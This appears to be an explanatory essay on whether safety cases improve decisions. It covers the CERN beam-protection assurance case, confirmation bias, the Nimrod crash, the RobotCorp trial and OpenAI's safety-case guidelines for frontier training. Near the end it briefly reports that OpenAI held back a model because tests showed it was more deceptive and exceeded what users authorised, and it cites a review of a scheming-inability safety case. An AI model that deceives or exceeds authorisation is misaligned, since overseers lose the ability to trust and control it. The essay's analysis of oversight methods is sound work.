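Counting the problems people find while writing a case is much easier than measuring whether the case improves decisions. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) counted them for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If something goes wrong, the protection system has 400 microseconds to steer the beams out of the machine and into a block of graphite.

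Four people wrote the case from twelve public documents, using a notation that attaches specific doubts, called defeaters, to claims. For example, one claim is that the order to remove the beams gets through within 100 microseconds, and a defeater is that the line carrying the order could be damaged. They answered that the line normally carries a continuous signal meaning "keep running". Damage would stop the signal, and the machine removes the beams when the signal stops.

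The finished case had 506 entries, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 working days. The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts checked the results.

| How the documents dealt with the doubt | Defeaters, first count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Described it and its safeguards precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Described it, but the safeguards were not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
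| Addressed it without giving details | 24 | 14 |
| Did not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Left the risk without a safeguard | 9 | 7 |
| The doubt was not relevant | 3 | 1 |

The main result is the ten defeaters that remained in the "did not explore" and "without a safeguard" rows, all ten of which CERN's experts confirmed were relevant. The experts also confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had originally called relevant, and identified six that it had missed or dismissed. Viger and colleagues therefore calculate that the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%.

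That percentage is probably too high, because the 108 include only doubts that the team or its expert reviewers thought of. If there were another 50 that nobody thought of, the team would have found 65%. CERN may also have known about the ten defeaters already, since its engineers know things that public documents leave out. When the team used the case to propose performance indicators, CERN replied that it already tracked corresponding measurements. Three of the four people who wrote the case work for a company that specialises in assurance cases, so they had an interest in a good result.

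Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of writing a safety case from the effect of studying a machine for 92 days. A fairer test could give half of a group of reviewers a safety case with its assumptions listed and the other half an ordinary report with the same facts. The researchers would remove one important assumption from both documents and count how many reviewers noticed, though noticing a gap is only a proxy for making a better decision. If the safety case raised the share who noticed from 40% to 60%, the formula gives about 95 reviewers in each group, which is far more practical than 4,700 systems.

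The study offers less evidence about listing assumptions, because only one of the 506 entries carries that label. However, a defeater can serve the same purpose. One claim was that the equipment for removing the beams would safely absorb stray particles. This depends on the beam having a normal density, which the equipment does not control. The team members wrote separate branches of the case and met regularly to find such dependencies. At the clinic, the same exercise could reveal that the sorter's supplier was relying on the nurse's rota.

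Viger and colleagues call the cost of CERN's safety case negligible next to the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. The clinic has a smaller budget. At an invented rate of £500 a day, 92 days of work would cost £46,000, enough to fund the clinic's alert to a second nurse for 15 years at £3,000 a year. The clinic's safety case should be much shorter than CERN's, but its cost still has to be compared with what else the money could do for patients.

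### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A safety case could also make a decision worse. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, raised the problem of confirmation bias in 2011. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and someone writing a safety case starts with a conclusion to support.

Suppose the clinic's author runs five different tests of an unsafe sorter, which has a 30% chance of passing each one by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An author who reports only the passes will therefore usually have a reassuring result to show the medical director. The author need not be dishonest to do this, because people can easily find reasons why a failed test was unrealistic.

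The usual example of a failed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. A safety case's main job is to make people examine such beliefs, and the accident shows that it can fail to do so, though one accident can't show how often this happens or whether another method would have exposed the danger.

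Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That defence is weaker for AI because, as Feakins and colleagues complain, most AI safety cases cover a finished model at release.

One remedy is to have outsiders review the case, as Barrett's team did when it found counter-examples to Google DeepMind's claim about oversight. Another is to make authors search for defeaters, as the CERN team did, although an author can fill a case with weak doubts that are easy to answer. A counter-case is harder to manipulate because somebody else argues for the opposite conclusion. At the clinic, a receptionist could write the case for "more than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages will be late". The receptionist would start with the clinic's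 record that the nurse is late for 2 in 1,000, which an author thinking only about the software would have left out.

These remedies are sensible, but they have drawbacks. Outside reviewers may lack information, and the person who writes a counter-case can be just as selective as the original author. The medical director also has to read both arguments. No experiment has shown which remedy reduces bias most.

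### What the RobotCorp trial found about its own method

The RobotCorp study tested a method for making explicit how a decision-maker understands a safety case. Four people played the decision-maker and the experts who write the case. They worked for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer.

Barrett and colleagues report that the method exposed assumptions and doubts that the safety argument alone did not make clear. It also led the team to widen the system's boundary and narrow the decision. They consider this the trial's central success because the analysis influenced the engineering rather than just describing it.

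The team could not make a case for its first proposal and changed the proposal until it could, which could be confirmation bias. That is less likely because the team gave up an inherited argument about oversight instead of defending it, and the new decision would not put the agent into use. But RobotCorp is imaginary, so nobody can find out whether the new decision would have turned out better. Barrett and colleagues also judged their own method, and no second team tackled the same problem without it.

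Under the method, the decision-maker writes a statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision instead of another. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each subject, explain it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and revise it. The proposed tests include retelling the argument as a clear narrative, defending it without AI help, and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

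The clinic could test the medical director's predictions by asking what would happen if 30 flagged messages were waiting when the nurse started work. At three minutes each, the nurse would open the last one after 87 minutes. A director who answered "the sorter has flagged them, so they're safe" would not understand the safety case well enough to rely on it.

The RobotCorp team designed its tests but never took them, so the trial doesn't show whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions. Even so, drafting the statements forced team members to admit that they still didn't understand parts of a case they had worked on. This is a warning for the clinic, where the director will probably have been less involved in the safety case than the people who wrote it.

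The team also sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They identified parts of the argument that had less justification. The sketch suggests that the method can be applied to a much more uncertain subject than factory robots, but not that it leads people to the right conclusion.

The benefit may come more from writing a safety case than from having one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases might work by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence valued the exercise but did not find its outputs directly useful. If this explanation is right, a clinic that asks a language model to write its whole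 safety case could get a convincing document but lose most of the benefit.

### What developers and researchers think

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documents to be required for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

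According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. This partly addresses confirmation bias, because people other than the author could reject the case. But the reviewers, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, would all work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure that the proposals would be enough, but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them.

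Seven weeks later, in its November post, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It said that its new requirements slowed the release of models but gave it more confidence. This is the company's own account, and it does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. OpenAI did hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to the company, tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI might have made the same decision without a safety case.

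Researchers disagree about how much priority safety cases deserve. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He thinks publishing a comprehensive case takes more work than it is worth, and for now prefers reports in which companies describe the risks they observe. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He also expects safety cases to change little about what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. Others reply that a company that wants to release a potentially dangerous model should have to explain why it is safe enough. These are the opinions of a few people close to the subject, and they don't settle which side is right.

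Greenblatt is also concerned that some tests would count in favour of a model if it passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed. The clinic can avoid this by deciding in advance what a bad result would change. For example, the medical director could write down that if the sorter misses three or more of last year's 2,920 urgent messages, the clinic will hire a second nurse before switching it on. If the director would go ahead with one nurse whatever the result, the test can't improve that decision, even with a careful write-up in the safety case.
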